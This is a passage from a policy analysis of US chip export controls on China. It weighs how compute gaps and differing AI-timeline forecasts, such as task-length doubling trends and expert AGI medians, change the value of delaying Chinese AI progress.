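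The compute gap could matter more if developers come to rely on AI systems to do their research. A developer with ten times as much compute as a rival could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. Chinese developers could then have models nearly as good as their competitors' and still do much less research.

### How AI timelines change the value of delay

Controls that delay China before 2030 are worth more if very capable AI arrives by then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI systems would go from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a working year in about three years. That would be before 2030, but this is a simple extrapolation and progress could slow.

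*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) expects it in 2047. The report's definition is demanding, since AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. AI could become dangerous in cyber attacks or weapons design well before it meets that standard.

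Suppose that until 2032 the controls keep China two years further behind than it would be without them, but that from then on they leave it one year less behind. If all that matters is how far behind China is when very capable AI arrives, the controls help when the chance of arrival before 2032 is more than one in three. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's trend would probably put the chance above that, while someone who accepts the median dates in the other survey would probably put it lower and worry more about a shortened window.

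This calculation probably understates the value of denying China chips early, because compute accumulates. A chip that China could not buy in 2027 would still have been running in 2030, and the results of research done on it would have been useful for even longer. But American developers benefit from a delay only if they use it. People who want time for safety research would gain little from two extra years if American laboratories spent them only on training larger models.

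If very capable AI arrives only in the 2040s, the chips that export controls kept from China in the 2020s would have worn out long before then. Chinese output could also have reached parity by that time, even if Nvidia grows quickly. Governments' ability to limit compute would matter more, and export controls could not hold China to a limit if it made all its own chips.
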